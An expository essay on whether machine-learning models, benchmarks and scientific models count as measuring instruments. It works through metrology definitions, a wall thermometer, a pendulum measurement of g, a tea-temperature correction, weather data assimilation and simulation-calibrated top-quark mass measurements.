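# Whether machine learning models and benchmarks can function as measuring instruments

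## What a measuring instrument is and what a model is

Measurement assigns values to properties of things, and for most of the history of science people did it with physical devices such as rulers, balances and thermometers. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from data, now write about neural networks that measure economic activity from satellite images and tests that measure the ability of programs. Philosophers of science disagree about how literally to take the word "measure" in these cases.

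Suppose a thermometer shows 21. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, receives a satellite photograph of a field and outputs 0.93 for the category "burnt". A language model, a program that produces text, answers a set of exam questions and scores 84%. People act on all three kinds of numbers, but whether all three are measurements depends on how measurement is defined.

### The definitions in the metrologists' vocabulary

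The standard reference for such terms is JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), known as the VIM. Metrology is the science of measurement, and JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which eight international organisations run together. The 2012 version is the third edition, first published in 2008, with small corrections. A draft of the fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between 21 April and 14 July 2026. It keeps the existing definition of measurement.

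JCGM's *2.1 measurement* defines measurement as a process of "experimentally obtaining one or more quantity values" that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. Three notes narrow this definition. Measurement does not apply to nominal properties, such as blood group, which have kinds but no order or size. It implies comparing quantities or counting things, and it presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated system. A 2013 annotation loosens the definition by giving "experimentally" a broad sense that includes the use of models as well as direct physical comparison.

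JCGM defines a measuring instrument as a "device used for making measurements", alone or together with supplementary devices. Whether a device qualifies therefore depends on what counts as a measurement. The definition sets no condition on how the device and the measured object must interact. A thermometer belongs to a narrower class, which JCGM's *3.3 indicating measuring instrument* defines by an output signal that carries information about the value of the quantity. These entries alone are not enough to determine whether a computer program is a measuring instrument. The annotation allows models to be part of the measurement process, but a part of that process need not be an instrument.

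The notes affect both the classifier and the exam. "Burnt" and "not burnt" are kinds, so a program that assigns one of them to a field does not measure anything in the VIM's sense. The number 0.93 changes little, since it is not an amount of burning. The ISO/IEC draft covers such cases in a new chapter on what it calls examination, with separate entries for uncertainty, calibration and traceability. The committee has also begun to look at AI. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of its January session, reports that a November 2025 workshop noted the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification and ended with a call for a terminology common to metrologists and AI researchers.

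The exam score comes from counting. If the exam has 500 questions, 84% means 420 correct answers, and the share of correct answers on those 500 questions is a quantity. But ability may allow only a ranking, in which case a rise from 40% to 50% need not reflect the same gain in ability as a rise from 80% to 90%. The draft vocabulary calls such properties ordinal and still counts them as quantities that can be measured.

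### One thermometer on a wall

The remaining terms are easiest to learn on the living-room thermometer, a glass tube with dyed alcohol in it.

The measurand is the quantity whose value someone wants to know, here the temperature of the air in the room. That description is imprecise, because the air by the window may be two degrees colder than the air by the sofa. A careful user would specify the location, height and time.

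The indication is the state of the instrument that the user reads off, such as the top of the alcohol column standing at the mark 21. The measurement outcome is the user's claim, based on one or more indications, that the air in the room has a certain temperature, within some uncertainty. This distinction comes from the philosopher Eran Tal. *Are the AI models used in science really models?*, a paper on neural networks in economics, adopts it and illustrates it with five thermometers that give five different readings for the boiling point of one liquid. To get one value from the five readings, the user has to make assumptions about how reliable each thermometer is, and those assumptions make up a model of the measurement.

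Calibration establishes how an instrument's indications relate to known values. The owner of the wall thermometer could put it in stirred water next to a more accurate one, warm the water in steps and record both readings at each step. If the wall thermometer always reads 0.4 °C too high around room temperature, the owner subtracts 0.4 from its indication, so 21.0 becomes an estimate of 20.6 °C. This correction doesn't change the thermometer itself. Shifting its scale would be an adjustment, which the vocabulary defines separately.

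The better thermometer must itself be calibrated. Its maker might have compared it with a laboratory's reference thermometer, which the laboratory had compared with a standard at a national institute. The institute works from the definition of the kelvin, which since 2019 has been based on a fixed value of a physical constant. Traceability is an unbroken, documented chain of such calibrations from the instrument to a reference standard.

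Some doubt remains at the end of it, and metrologists put a number on the doubt. Suppose that reading the scale by eye contributes an uncertainty of 0.3 degrees, the comparison in the bucket 0.1, and the cool wall behind the tube 0.4. If the three sources are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

u = √(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.5

The result is therefore 20.6 °C with an uncertainty of 0.5 °C. JCGM's *2.9 measurement result* gives a single value with an uncertainty as the general form of a result. Averaging ten readings would help a little, since JCGM notes that the average of repeated indications usually has a smaller uncertainty. It would not remove the effect of the wall, which is the same in all ten readings.

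Metrologists have not agreed on how to define measurement uncertainty. According to the minutes of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, its two working groups considered replacing the older mathematical definition with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two-thirds favoured the change and half, including some of those in favour, wanted more justification for it. The draft fourth edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology keeps the old wording.

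### Direct, derived and complex measurement

A thermometer reading leads almost directly to an answer, but most scientific measurement takes more steps. In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Wendy Parker classified measurements by the steps they involve. Florian Boge quotes this paper at length and criticises it in *Models*.

In a direct measurement, someone uses an indication to give the quantity of interest a preliminary value, without any "explicit symbolic calculation". Reading a length off a ruler is the simplest example. In a derived measurement, someone calculates the value from direct measurements of other quantities, using a reliable principle or a definition. For example, one can calculate a stone's density by weighing it, finding its volume from the water it displaces, and dividing mass by volume. A complex measurement combines several direct or derived measurements into an outcome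 more informative than any subset of them could provide. Boge's examples include a 2006 study by Ley and colleagues on diet and gut bacteria. The researchers sequenced bacterial RNA from stool samples and measured how much weight the participants lost, and they needed both measurements to relate gut bacteria to weight loss.

The three classes are not sharply separated. Boge counts even the average of several ruler readings as derived, which would put nearly all scientific measurement in that class, while Parker's wording, with its "other parameters", is narrower. Parker counts a digital display showing a number as an indication, so computers can be considered too. Boge holds that every measurement includes a direct stage, at which the readout of a physical device supplies a value. When a classifier labels fields in satellite images, the satellite's camera is the obvious candidate for that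 stage, but an exam for a language model has no equally obvious candidate.

### Two senses of "model"

A scientific model represents some part of the world, its target, in a simplified form that people can reason with. The ideal gas model, for example, misrepresents how the particles of a real gas interact, but engineers still use the ideal gas law. Philosophers distinguish many types of model, including toy models, which are extremely simple and strongly idealised, and data models, which are arrangements of data that represent a phenomenon. The ellipses that Kepler fitted to recorded positions of the planets are a data model of their orbits.

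In machine learning, a model is a function fitted to data. Write it as f_θ(x), where x is an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and θ stands for the function's adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the process of setting them. The developers collect n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a known answer yᵢ, and choose a loss function L that grows with the mismatch between the output and the answer. A computer then changes θ step by step so as to make the average loss

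(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as it can. Drawing the best straight line through points on graph paper is the same kind of exercise with two parameters. Large language models have billions, and their basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text.

A neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. A classifier usually ends with a step that turns the last activations into numbers between 0 and 1, such as the 0.93. That number can be treated as a probability only if about 93 out of 100 photographs with that output do show burnt fields, and someone has to check this. Machine learning researchers call this property calibration. The term "probability calibration" distinguishes it from the calibration that the thermometer's owner did with the bucket. A benchmark, such as the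 exam, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to evaluate and compare AI systems.

*Are the AI models used in science really models?* emphasizes that nothing in the training procedure requires the function to represent anything. It argues against the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who proposed that deep neural networks, those with many layers, function in science as toy models do, by supplying "how-possibly" explanations. For example, a network that predicts diseases from health records shows that diagnosis from records alone is possible, though it does not explain how any particular patient fell ill. The paper answers that economists use networks to predict and measure, not to provide such explanations. It also argues that networks are not data models. The average height in a sample is a data model, but taking the average is a method for producing one, and the paper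 classes networks as methods. It allows exceptions in some sciences, since the predecessors of the early image-processing networks came from researchers who wanted to represent the visual system of living organisms.

The paper concludes from this that the networks are measuring instruments. This step is weaker than the ones before it, because taking an average also processes data, and few people would call it an instrument. Boge would class such calculation as inference, and he calls models cognitive instruments, meaning aids to reasoning about what physical devices register. But his argument concerns mathematical models and computer simulations, so extending it to trained networks requires further argument.

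The computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, accepts that trained systems are instruments and asks what is unusual about them. The maker of a thermometer knows in advance, from physics, how the height of the column depends on temperature. In a learned instrument, that relation comes from the training data, the loss function and the developers' other choices, so two trained systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

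### Five questions for every case

The definitions allow all of these positions. It is more useful to ask how closely, and in what ways, each device resembles the thermometer.

1. Does the target itself bring about the change in the output? Warm air heats the alcohol, the alcohol expands and the column rises. A thermometer stuck at 21 is correct whenever the room happens to be at 21, and it measures nothing. Boge makes this kind of causation a condition for being a measuring instrument.

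2. Does the measurand have a specification that is independent of the device? Physics defines temperature without mentioning alcohol or glass, so it makes sense to say that a thermometer is wrong. If "mathematical ability" meant only the score on one particular test, that test could never be wrong. Psychologists treat this problem under the name of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is supposed to reflect.

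3. Can someone check the device against a reference that does not depend on it? The owner of the thermometer had a bucket, a better thermometer and a chain of calibrations behind that. For a classifier the reference is often a set of labels that people assigned by looking at the same photographs.

4. Do independent devices agree? An alcohol thermometer works by expansion and many electronic ones by a change in electrical resistance. They have few faults in common, so their agreement is evidence that both are right. Two thermometers from a batch with a misprinted scale will agree as well. Networks trained on the same data may be in that position.

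5. Does the thing stay the same while someone measures it? A thermometer takes a little heat from the air around it, far too little to matter in a living room. With a published exam the effect can be large, because the questions may end up in the training data of the next language model, whose score then depends partly on having met them before.

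## The pendulum and the cup of tea: whether a model needed for a measurement is itself an instrument

A pendulum can be used to measure g, the acceleration of a freely falling body. The user measures the pendulum's length and the time it takes to swing back and forth, then calculates g with a formula from a mathematical model. Some philosophers count that model as a measuring instrument alongside the pendulum, while others regard it only as an aid to interpreting what the pendulum does. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computer simulations that correct a thermometer's reading.

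### A value for g and one correction

The model treats the pendulum as a point mass on a weightless string of length ℓ. If θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, Newton's second law gives

ℓ · d²θ/dt² = −g sin θ

For small angles, in radians, sin θ is almost equal to θ. The equation then describes a regular oscillation with the period T = 2π√(ℓ/g), and solving for g gives

g = 4π²ℓ/T²

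IUAC's *Pendulum*, a set of demonstrations from an Indian research centre, lists twelve readings from a pendulum 29.9 cm long. The pendulum interrupted a laser beam as it swung, and a computer timed the interruptions. With a period of 1.0952 seconds, the formula gives

g = 39.478 × 0.299 / 1.0952² ≈ 9.84 m/s²

The twelve periods differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the timing is very precise. But a mistake in the length or in the formula would shift all twelve results in the same direction.

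One such mistake comes from replacing sin θ with θ. According to *Data Acquisition Pendulum*, the University of Birmingham's instructions for a student experiment, a swing that reaches the angle θ₀ lowers the frequency by a fraction of about θ₀²/16. The period becomes longer by about the same fraction. If the bob swung out to 10 degrees (0.1745 radians), the fraction is 0.0019. Correcting for it gives a period of 1.0931 seconds, the time a very small swing would have taken, and raises g from 9.84 to 9.88.

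This correction moves the result further from 9.81, the accepted value in the Birmingham instructions. The comparison is rough because gravity varies by about half a per cent between the equator and the poles, but the length measurement is an obvious possible source of error. The effective length, ℓ in the formula, ends at a point inside the bob, where a ruler cannot reach, and a length two millimetres shorter would bring 9.88 down to 9.81. Pook, in *Scientific Instruments*, calls the effective length the practical difficulty in measuring g. Captain Henry Kater dealt with it by building a reversible pendulum, which can hang from either of two pivots. When the period is the same from both pivots, the distance between them is the effective length.

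The model also helps to separate the effect of gravity from that of the apparatus. The values of g in the Indian list rise from 9.840 to 9.842 during the experiment. If the swing died down from 5 to 4.7 degrees, the period would shorten enough to explain this, though a small drift in the electronics could explain it too. The same reading of 1.0952 seconds corresponds to a g of 9.84 for a tiny swing and 9.88 for a swing of 10 degrees, so the reading alone is not enough to determine g.

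### The argument from indispensability

In 2009 the philosopher Margaret Morrison used the pendulum to argue that models "themselves can function as measuring instruments" (quoted by Boge). She thought this was fairly straightforward for physical models but less so for mathematical ones, such as the model of the pendulum. Getting a realistic value of g from a pendulum requires corrections that come from the model, so the model is as necessary as the string and the bob.

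Morrison and the historian of economics Mary Morgan had put forward similar views in 1999. Boumans (2005), in *Measurement Outside the Laboratory*, described what such a model needs. It must represent the phenomenon mathematically, including an invariant relationship between the property to be measured and something observable about the instrument. For the pendulum, this is the relationship between g and the period. The instrument should also work as a "nomological machine", an arrangement stable enough to behave in a lawlike way. Experimenters often secure that stability by shielding their equipment, but Boumans adds that the relationship can also hold where the environment's influence is negligible, which makes accurate measurement possible outside the laboratory. The period is an attribute of the physical pendulum, so his conditions fit Morrison's example best if the model and the pendulum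 are taken together.

Boge reconstructs Morrison's reasoning as an argument from indispensability:

1. Scientists have to idealise and simplify when they apply theory to a physical measurement, so models are indispensable for realistic measurement outcomes.
2. Anything indispensable for realistic measurement outcomes is a measuring instrument, or functions as one.
3. Therefore models are measuring instruments, or function as such.

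He accepts that measurement usually requires some modelling, and the corrections above support this. He objects to concluding that the models are therefore instruments. Measuring includes physical actions, such as holding a ruler against the string, and inferences, such as multiplying by 4π². Models can be indispensable to the inferences without being instruments.

One of Boge's counterexamples is a coffee maker. He imagines a technician so addicted to caffeine that she cannot operate the equipment properly before her coffee. If no one else can operate the equipment, the coffee maker is indispensable for the measurement, and by the argument's second premise it would be a measuring instrument.

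That refutes the premise, but a defender of Morrison could narrow it to say that an instrument is anything indispensable that helps to determine the value. This would exclude the coffee, which affects only whether the measurement takes place, and include the model, which changes the result from 9.84 to 9.88. But it would also include π, since nobody can calculate g from ℓ and T without it. *Models, Measurement, and Simulation* (Singh, 2022), a seminar outline of Morrison's paper, records a distinction that might exclude π, between calculation, which manipulates symbols, and modelling, which has a causal connection to instruments that generate data from a physical source. In this example, however, the causal connection runs from the Earth to the pendulum. The philosopher Ronald Giere made this point against Morrison in a passage that *Computer simulations and experiments* (Massimi and Bhimji,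 2015) quotes. He writes that the real instrument is the pendulum, "which interacts causally with the Earth's gravitational field", and that the models are abstract objects which interact causally with nothing.

Morrison's wording also permits a weaker claim. She writes that using the pendulum requires a sophisticated model "that renders it a measuring instrument". Boge notices that "it" could refer to the pendulum, but he thinks it refers to the model, because models are Morrison's subject. If "it" is the pendulum, the claim is that a weight on a string becomes an instrument for measuring g only when someone has a suitable model of it. This reading fits Morrison's description of the apparatus and the model as functioning in many respects as a single system. Boge could agree with the weaker claim, since he holds that people can grasp what an instrument measures only through models. But the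 need for a model does not imply the stronger claim that the model is itself an instrument.

### A thermometer that cools the tea

In the pendulum example, the corrections take a few lines of algebra. When a computer calculates them, a physical machine shows a number on its screen, which makes it more tempting to call that machine an instrument.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case that calls for such a correction. Someone puts a mercury thermometer into a very small cup of hot tea to find the tea's temperature at that moment. The thermometer is colder than the tea and takes heat from it, so when the mercury stops rising, the tea is cooler than when the thermometer went in.

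Suppose the cup holds 20 grams of tea, which needs about 84 joules of heat to warm by one degree, and the thermometer needs 4.2 joules. The thermometer starts at 20 °C and settles at 76.0 °C. If no heat escapes, the heat that the tea has lost equals the heat that the thermometer has gained. With T₀ as the original temperature of the tea,

84 × (T₀ − 76.0) = 4.2 × (76.0 − 20)

and T₀ is 78.8 °C. In a real cup, heat also passes into the china and the air while the mercury rises. A simulation can take account of this by dividing the time into short steps and calculating the flows of heat in each step. The user would run it with different starting temperatures until one of them led to a final reading of 76.0.

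Van Fraassen's example did not involve computers, but Parker, in *Computer Simulation, Measurement and Data Assimilation*, extends it to cases where a simulation supplies the corrected value. She concludes that "simulation results can be direct measurement outcomes", but holds that a simulation on its own measures nothing about the system it simulates, because measuring requires physical interaction with that system and someone who runs a simulation interacts only with the computer. In a footnote she agrees with Morrison that simulation models can function as measuring instruments, but only in the sense that a computer or a calculator can be part of a measurement process. She adds in another footnote that one could also call the tea example a derived measurement, by treating 76.0 as a correct value for the later temperature and calculating the earlier one from it.

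Boge finds a stronger argument in Parker's paper and calls it the argument from physical involvement. On his reconstruction, the state of an apparatus is an indication if people can interpret it as a readout and use the apparatus in measuring. A measurement is direct if someone uses an indication to give the quantity of interest a preliminary value. When a simulation corrects a thermometer's reading, the computer's display meets both conditions for an indication, so the computer can function as a measuring instrument.

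Parker's text does not support this interpretation of the tea example. She distinguishes the indication, which is the height of the mercury, from the raw reading of 76.0 and from the measurement outcome, which would be 78.8 with an uncertainty. Her definition of direct measurement allows calculations that correct a reading for interference, but it requires that the indication itself be produced without explicit symbolic calculation. The number on the computer's screen is the result of such calculation, so 78.8 is not an indication, though it can be the outcome of a direct measurement. Boge's version of the definition omits this restriction on indications.

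His argument is stronger when applied to Parker's examples of derived measurement. Astronomers could measure the present positions of the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, combine them with earlier measurements of the three masses, and run a simulation backwards to find where the bodies were five months ago. Parker says the result may be a raw instrument reading if it still needs correction for errors in the simulation. She defines a raw reading as what someone gets by reading an indication, so the computer's display would then have to be an indication.

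### Boge's objections to the computer as an instrument

Boge replies that not every apparatus used in a measurement is a measuring instrument. He would restrict indications to devices that are directly involved in direct measurement, such as rulers, Geiger counters and particle detectors. The coffee maker also illustrates this, because it is physically involved in the technician's work. A plain coffee maker has no readout, so it does not meet the conditions in Boge's reconstruction, but one with a digital clock would if the technician used the clock to time her readings. It would then be reasonable to call the clock an instrument, which weakens the example. The conditions are still too loose, since they would also admit a display that shows only the result of a calculation.

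The exact boundary of an instrument is hard to locate. A referee raised this objection to Boge using the example of a drift chamber, a detector in which a charged particle knocks electrons out of gas atoms. The resulting charge produces a signal in a wire, a converter turns the signal into digits, and a computer transforms the digits several times before any physicist sees them. Boge counts the untransformed digital signal as an indication and everything after it as inference. He bases this distinction on what the models describe. Models used to calibrate an instrument describe how it will react to the measured system, while a simulation model describes only the system.

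The tea example does not fit this distinction, because the calculation includes the thermometer's starting temperature and the heat needed to warm it, and so describes how the thermometer and the tea affect each other. By Boge's criterion the model belongs with calibration, even if a computer simulation performs the calculation. This does not make the computer a thermometer, but what the model describes cannot be the reason to rule it out as an instrument.

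Boge also objects that a simulation's display is not a readout of the target. On one account, a simulation is an argument that a computer carries out automatically, so its output is a conclusion. On another, it is an experiment on the computer, so its output is a readout of the computer's state. Researchers then have to infer the state of the tea or the planets from the computer's state through a chain of approximations. They have replaced continuous equations with small steps, written the steps as code, and translated the code into machine instructions, and each stage can introduce errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that the choice of compiler, the program that does the last translation, can change the result. Boge sets aside a third account, in which models are measuring instruments and simulations are therefore experiments on the target,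 because it assumes what Morrison and Parker would have to show.

These objections refute the claim that the display is an indication of the target, but not Parker's claim about outcomes, because she describes every measurement outcome as something that people infer. The value 78.8 can be both a conclusion about the tea and a measurement outcome.

### Whether a measuring instrument must touch its target

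The more basic disagreement is about causal contact. Giere (2009), in *Is computer simulation changing the face of experimentation?*, accepts Morrison's premises about how simulation models resemble other scientific models, but denies that running a simulation is therefore as good as doing an experiment. An experiment can raise or lower confidence that a model fits its target, because the experimenter interacts causally with the target. A simulation involves only the model and the computer, so running it gives no further reason to think the model fits.

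Boge supports the requirement with a thought experiment. A physicist knows by clairvoyance what states a system will go through, and adjusts the display of a device so that it always matches them. The correlation is perfect, but the device is a poor measuring instrument because the system does not cause the changes in the display. Lusk (2016), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, describes a device with the opposite fault. It produces random numbers whenever it touches water, so water causes its output, but nobody could learn the depth of a lake from it. An instrument thus needs a causal connection that makes its state depend on the quantity in an orderly way.

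Massimi and Bhimji, a philosopher and a physicist, object that "causal interaction" can mean several things. In the most direct sense, experimenters compare a quantity with observed data, as when they check a spectrometer against the known spectral lines of hydrogen. Less directly, they track how one quantity acts on another, as James Joule did in the 1840s when he stirred water with paddle wheels and compared the mechanical work with the rise in temperature. Least directly, they infer that something exists because it best explains a signal against a well-understood background. Carl Anderson discovered the positron this way, from a track that curved like an electron's but in the opposite direction. Massimi and Bhimji argue that the simulations physicists used in discovering the Higgs boson fit all three senses.

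They admit that none of the three captures physical contact in the strict sense, like that between the pendulum's mass and the Earth's, but argue that such contact is neither sufficient nor necessary for measurement. It is clearly not sufficient, since someone who pushes a coffee cup across a table exerts a force on it but doesn't measure that force without a model that relates it to the cup's motion. Giere can accept this and still hold that contact is necessary.

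They argue that it isn't necessary by using the philosopher Marc Lange's example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Lange explains why it has four equilibrium positions from the geometry of its possible configurations, without mentioning the particular forces on the bobs. But this explanation is not a measurement. Someone who wanted to know g at a particular place couldn't work it out from the geometry, and would still need a pendulum there or some other device that responds to gravity.

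Lusk offers a better counterexample to the idea that simulations can never measure. A programmer could make a computer simulate a stopwatch and then time a race with it. The simulated stopwatch would have the same connection to the race as an ordinary one, so a simulation of an instrument can sometimes take the instrument's place. But the parallel to simulating the tea would be simulating the race, and the example does not show that doing so could reveal how long the real race lasted.

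Boge proposes a more useful test than "contact". When an instrument changes unexpectedly, people should be able to recognise that the measured system caused the change. If the reading on a thermometer in the tea suddenly drops, someone may have added cold milk. Boge argues that if a simulation does something unexpected, the cause must lie in the model, its implementation or the computer, because the target cannot affect the simulation.

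That is true of a simulation that runs on its own, but a simulation that corrects a thermometer reading takes that reading as input. Suppose the tea was cooler than expected and the mercury settles at 71.0 instead of 76.0. The corrected value falls from 78.8 to about 73.6, and the tea caused the fall. Boge requires the connection to be sufficiently direct, so he could answer that this one is too remote. But then directness is a matter of degree, and in the drift chamber many steps can lie between a particle and a number that physicists accept as data. Lusk argues that calculations can preserve the empirical character of measured data if their assumptions accurately represent the situation.

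The test does show which part of the result the tea controls. The 76.0 °C came from the thermometer, and the remaining 2.8 degrees came mostly from the model. If the user had entered twice the correct heat capacity for the thermometer, the correction would have been 5.6 degrees, and finding the mistake would have required another measurement. For example, the user could warm the thermometer to 75 °C and put it into an identical cup of tea. If the original correction was right, the thermometer should settle at about 78.6 °C. If the doubled correction was right, the original tea was at 81.6 °C, and the warmed thermometer should settle near 81 °C.

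### Weather maps with gaps in the observations

The line between what the target contributes and what the model contributes is less clear in Parker's main case, atmospheric data assimilation. Meteorologists use it to estimate the state of the atmosphere where nobody has taken a reading. They start with a computer forecast based on earlier observations, compare it with new observations, and look for a state that fits both, given the uncertainty of each.

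One day in 1985, a fault at a telecommunications centre held back many of the observations from North Africa. A model's forecast filled the gap, and the finished wind map showed a large vortex there. Satellite observations that the meteorologists had not used for the map confirmed the vortex. Some commentators said that a realistic forecast model could count as an independent observing system. Parker disagrees, because the forecast started from earlier observations. The atmosphere influenced the map over North Africa through those observations and whatever readings remained. If an unexpected storm had formed in the gap, the map could have missed it.

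The same method can produce values for a quantity that was not among its inputs. A team led by Gilbert Compo reconstructed the weather since 1871. Over land they used only air pressure observations, deliberately leaving out thermometer, wind and satellite data. Some sceptics had attributed the apparent warming over land to badly placed thermometers and the heat of cities. In 2013 the team used the reconstruction to test this claim and found a similar warming over land. Errors in the land thermometers could not have entered the reconstruction directly, so this is strong evidence against the sceptics' explanation.

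Compo and his colleagues found, however, that the two sets of temperatures differed somewhat more than their stated uncertainties allowed, which suggests that those uncertainties were too small. In her 2017 paper, Parker therefore describes data assimilation as a measuring practice still under development. Meteorologists have no independent record of the whole atmosphere to calibrate it against, and they often publish its results as best estimates without stating their uncertainty.

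## Simulations in the measurement of the top quark's mass: models as cognitive instruments

Like the meteorologists, particle physicists who measure the mass of the top quark have no known value to check their method against, because no top quark of known mass is available. The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle, with about the mass of a tungsten atom, and it decays within about 10⁻²⁵ seconds. Light travels only about a fiftieth of the width of a proton in that time, so no top quark reaches a detector. Physicists infer its mass from the particles it decays into, using computer simulations at almost every step.

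Boge described such simulations as reliable instruments in a 2021 article. In *Models* he uses the same case to argue that they are cognitive instruments, which help people reason, and not measuring instruments.

### From detector signals to a mass

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, colliding protons sometimes produce a top quark together with its antiparticle. Each decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, another short-lived particle. The W boson then decays either into two lighter quarks or into a neutrino and a charged particle such as an electron. The bottom quarks and lighter quarks each produce a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The detector registers the jets and the charged particle, but the neutrino escapes undetected.

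Energy and momentum are conserved, so the mass of the top quark follows from those of its decay products:

m² = (E_b + E_W)² − |p_b + p_W|²

E is energy and p is momentum, in units where the speed of light is 1. Physicists state the result in GeV, a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton.

This formula would be enough if the detector recorded every energy correctly and physicists knew which jet came from which quark. But some energy disappears in gaps between the detector's parts, particles stray from one jet into another, and other collisions at the same moment add energy. Physicists therefore compare the real collisions with simulated ones. *First combination of Tevatron and LHC measurements of the top-quark mass* (ATLAS, CDF, CMS and D0 Collaborations, 2014) describes a common way to do this, the template method. Physicists choose an input mass, say 170 GeV, and simulate the collisions,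 the jets and the detector's response. They analyse the simulated signals much as they would real ones, which gives a distribution of reconstructed masses. They repeat this with other input masses, and the measured value is the input mass whose distribution best fits the real collisions. The simulation thus establishes which indications go with which values, as the bucket of water did for the wall thermometer.

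The four collaborations combined eleven measurements from the LHC and the Tevatron, an older collider near Chicago, and got 173.34 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.76 GeV. The ATLAS and CMS Collaborations (2024), in *Combination of measurements of the top quark mass*, combined fifteen measurements from the LHC and got 172.52 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.33 GeV. All of these measurements relied on simulations for calibration.

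It is not entirely clear what these numbers refer to. The input mass is a setting of the simulation program. In 2014 the four collaborations expected it to differ by up to about 1 GeV from the pole mass, a formal definition of the quark's mass in physical theory. That difference is larger than their stated uncertainty. Ten years later theorists were still studying how the setting relates to the definitions in the theory. The simulation therefore also helps to define the measurand, whereas the pendulum's user could say what g is without mentioning the model of the pendulum.

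### Tuning a simulation on the data it helps to interpret

Physicists cannot calculate from basic theory exactly how a quark turns into a jet, so they use simplified models and adjust the parameters to fit data, which is called tuning. One program, PYTHIA, treats the force between quarks as a string that stretches and breaks, while another, HERWIG, gathers quarks into clusters that decay. Much of the data behind the standard settings comes from collisions between electrons and positrons. In proton collisions, a bottom quark can also interact with the remains of the protons, so settings that work for electron-positron collisions may be wrong there.

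Corcella, Franceschini and Kim (2017), in *Fragmentation Uncertainties in Hadronic Observables for Top-quark Mass Measurements*, therefore studied the possibility of tuning a simulation on the same top quark collisions that physicists use to measure the mass. The danger is circularity, because the tuning could smuggle in an assumed value of the mass. To avoid it, they looked for observables that depend strongly on the parameters and hardly at all on the mass. They expressed each dependence as

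Δ = (θ/O) · (∂O/∂θ)

which is the percentage by which an observable O changes when a parameter θ grows by one per cent.

The mass of a jet from a bottom quark would be a bad choice for setting α, the parameter for how strongly quarks radiate. In calculations with PYTHIA, the jet's mass rises by 0.23% if the top quark is one per cent heavier, and by 0.22% if α is one per cent higher. If physicists assume a top quark that is one per cent too light, their simulated jets also come out too light, and they compensate by setting α about one per cent too high. The simulation then matches the real jets, which looks like a confirmation even though the assumed top quark mass is wrong.

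The spread of energy around a jet's axis is a better choice. The average that Corcella and colleagues used to measure it changes by 0.78% when α changes by 1%, but by only about 0.007% when the top quark's mass changes by 1%. The same wrong assumption would then shift α by less than a hundredth of a per cent.

Boge describes the remaining dependence as negligible. Corcella and colleagues are more cautious and write that in practice every observable keeps some sensitivity to the mass. Using only simulated collisions, they found that physicists would have to know the parameters to between 1 and 10% to keep the simulation from adding more than 0.5 GeV to the uncertainty in the mass. But measuring the average of each observable to 1% would leave uncertainties of around 100% or more on the parameters, since several of them affect the observables in similar ways. They still conclude that combining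 many observables measured to 1% could provide useful constraints.

Physicists already correct jet energies using the same data from which they measure the top quark's mass. They know from other experiments that the W boson has a mass of about 80.4 GeV. If pairs of jets from W bosons give a mass of 78.8 GeV on average, the measured jet energies are about 2% too low, and they can fit this correction together with the top quark's mass.

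### The argument from calibration

Technicians do something similar when they calibrate a pressure gauge in the plant where it will be used rather than in a workshop, which removes errors caused by the difference between the two places. Tuning on top quark collisions would remove errors caused by the difference between electrons and protons. Corcella and colleagues don't expect the resulting settings to be useful for anything except measuring the top quark's mass, just as a gauge adjusted for one pipe may be wrong on another.

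Boge argues from this similarity that some models function as measuring instruments. If adjusting a model serves the same purpose in a measurement as adjusting an instrument, then the model has the same function there as the instrument. In some measurements, both adjustments serve to reduce the uncertainty of the result. Not everyone who studies tuning would accept the comparison. Hasse and Lenhard, writing in 2017 about tuning in thermodynamics, avoided the word "calibration" because it makes models look a bit like precision instruments.

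Boge accepts the shared purpose but denies that a shared function follows. He again separates the physical side of a measurement from the inferential side, and reducing errors on either side improves the result. He supports this with the uncertainties that the four collaborations published in 2014. Grouped together, and combined with the same formula as the wall thermometer's, they are:

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution (GeV) |
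|---|---|
| Theory and modelling of the collisions | 0.54 |
| Jet energies | 0.42 |
| Limited number of collisions | 0.27 |
| Detector, background and other effects | 0.20 |

The table lists models and equipment together, and the physicists add up all the errors. This doesn't show that models and equipment play the same role in the measurement, so the table supports the argument from calibration less than it first seems to. Although an eye is not a thermometer, the user of the wall thermometer also combined the error of reading by eye with the effect of the cool wall.

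Boge admits that the published groups mix models with equipment, but he thinks one can still separate the two within each group. The size of the detector's cells limits its resolution. Changing the resolution's impact would require an action, such as building smaller cells, whereas changing the impact of a faulty model would require only thought.

An example from the same publication makes this less clear. At CDF, one of the Tevatron experiments, physicists improved the energy resolution for jets from bottom quarks without building smaller cells. They used a neural network that combined the usual energy measurements with particle tracks and the locations of particle decays in the jet. Boge answers a related objection, that physicists use models to estimate how much the resolution contributes to the uncertainty, by saying that estimating a contribution does not change it. But the CDF network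 improved the values for the jet energies themselves. Boge could still reply that the cells were as coarse as before and that the network only extracted more information from their signals. This reply preserves the distinction between equipment and inference, but it means that resolution, as physicists use the word, is not a property of the equipment alone.

Rebuilding a detector changes only the signals from future collisions, whereas retuning a simulation leaves all the signals as they were and changes what physicists conclude from them. The 2024 combination used collisions from 2011 and 2012, but ATLAS's own part of it differs slightly from an earlier ATLAS result because the physicists changed their assumptions about how errors in different measurements are related. This supports Boge, because adjusting a thermometer doesn't change its past readings.

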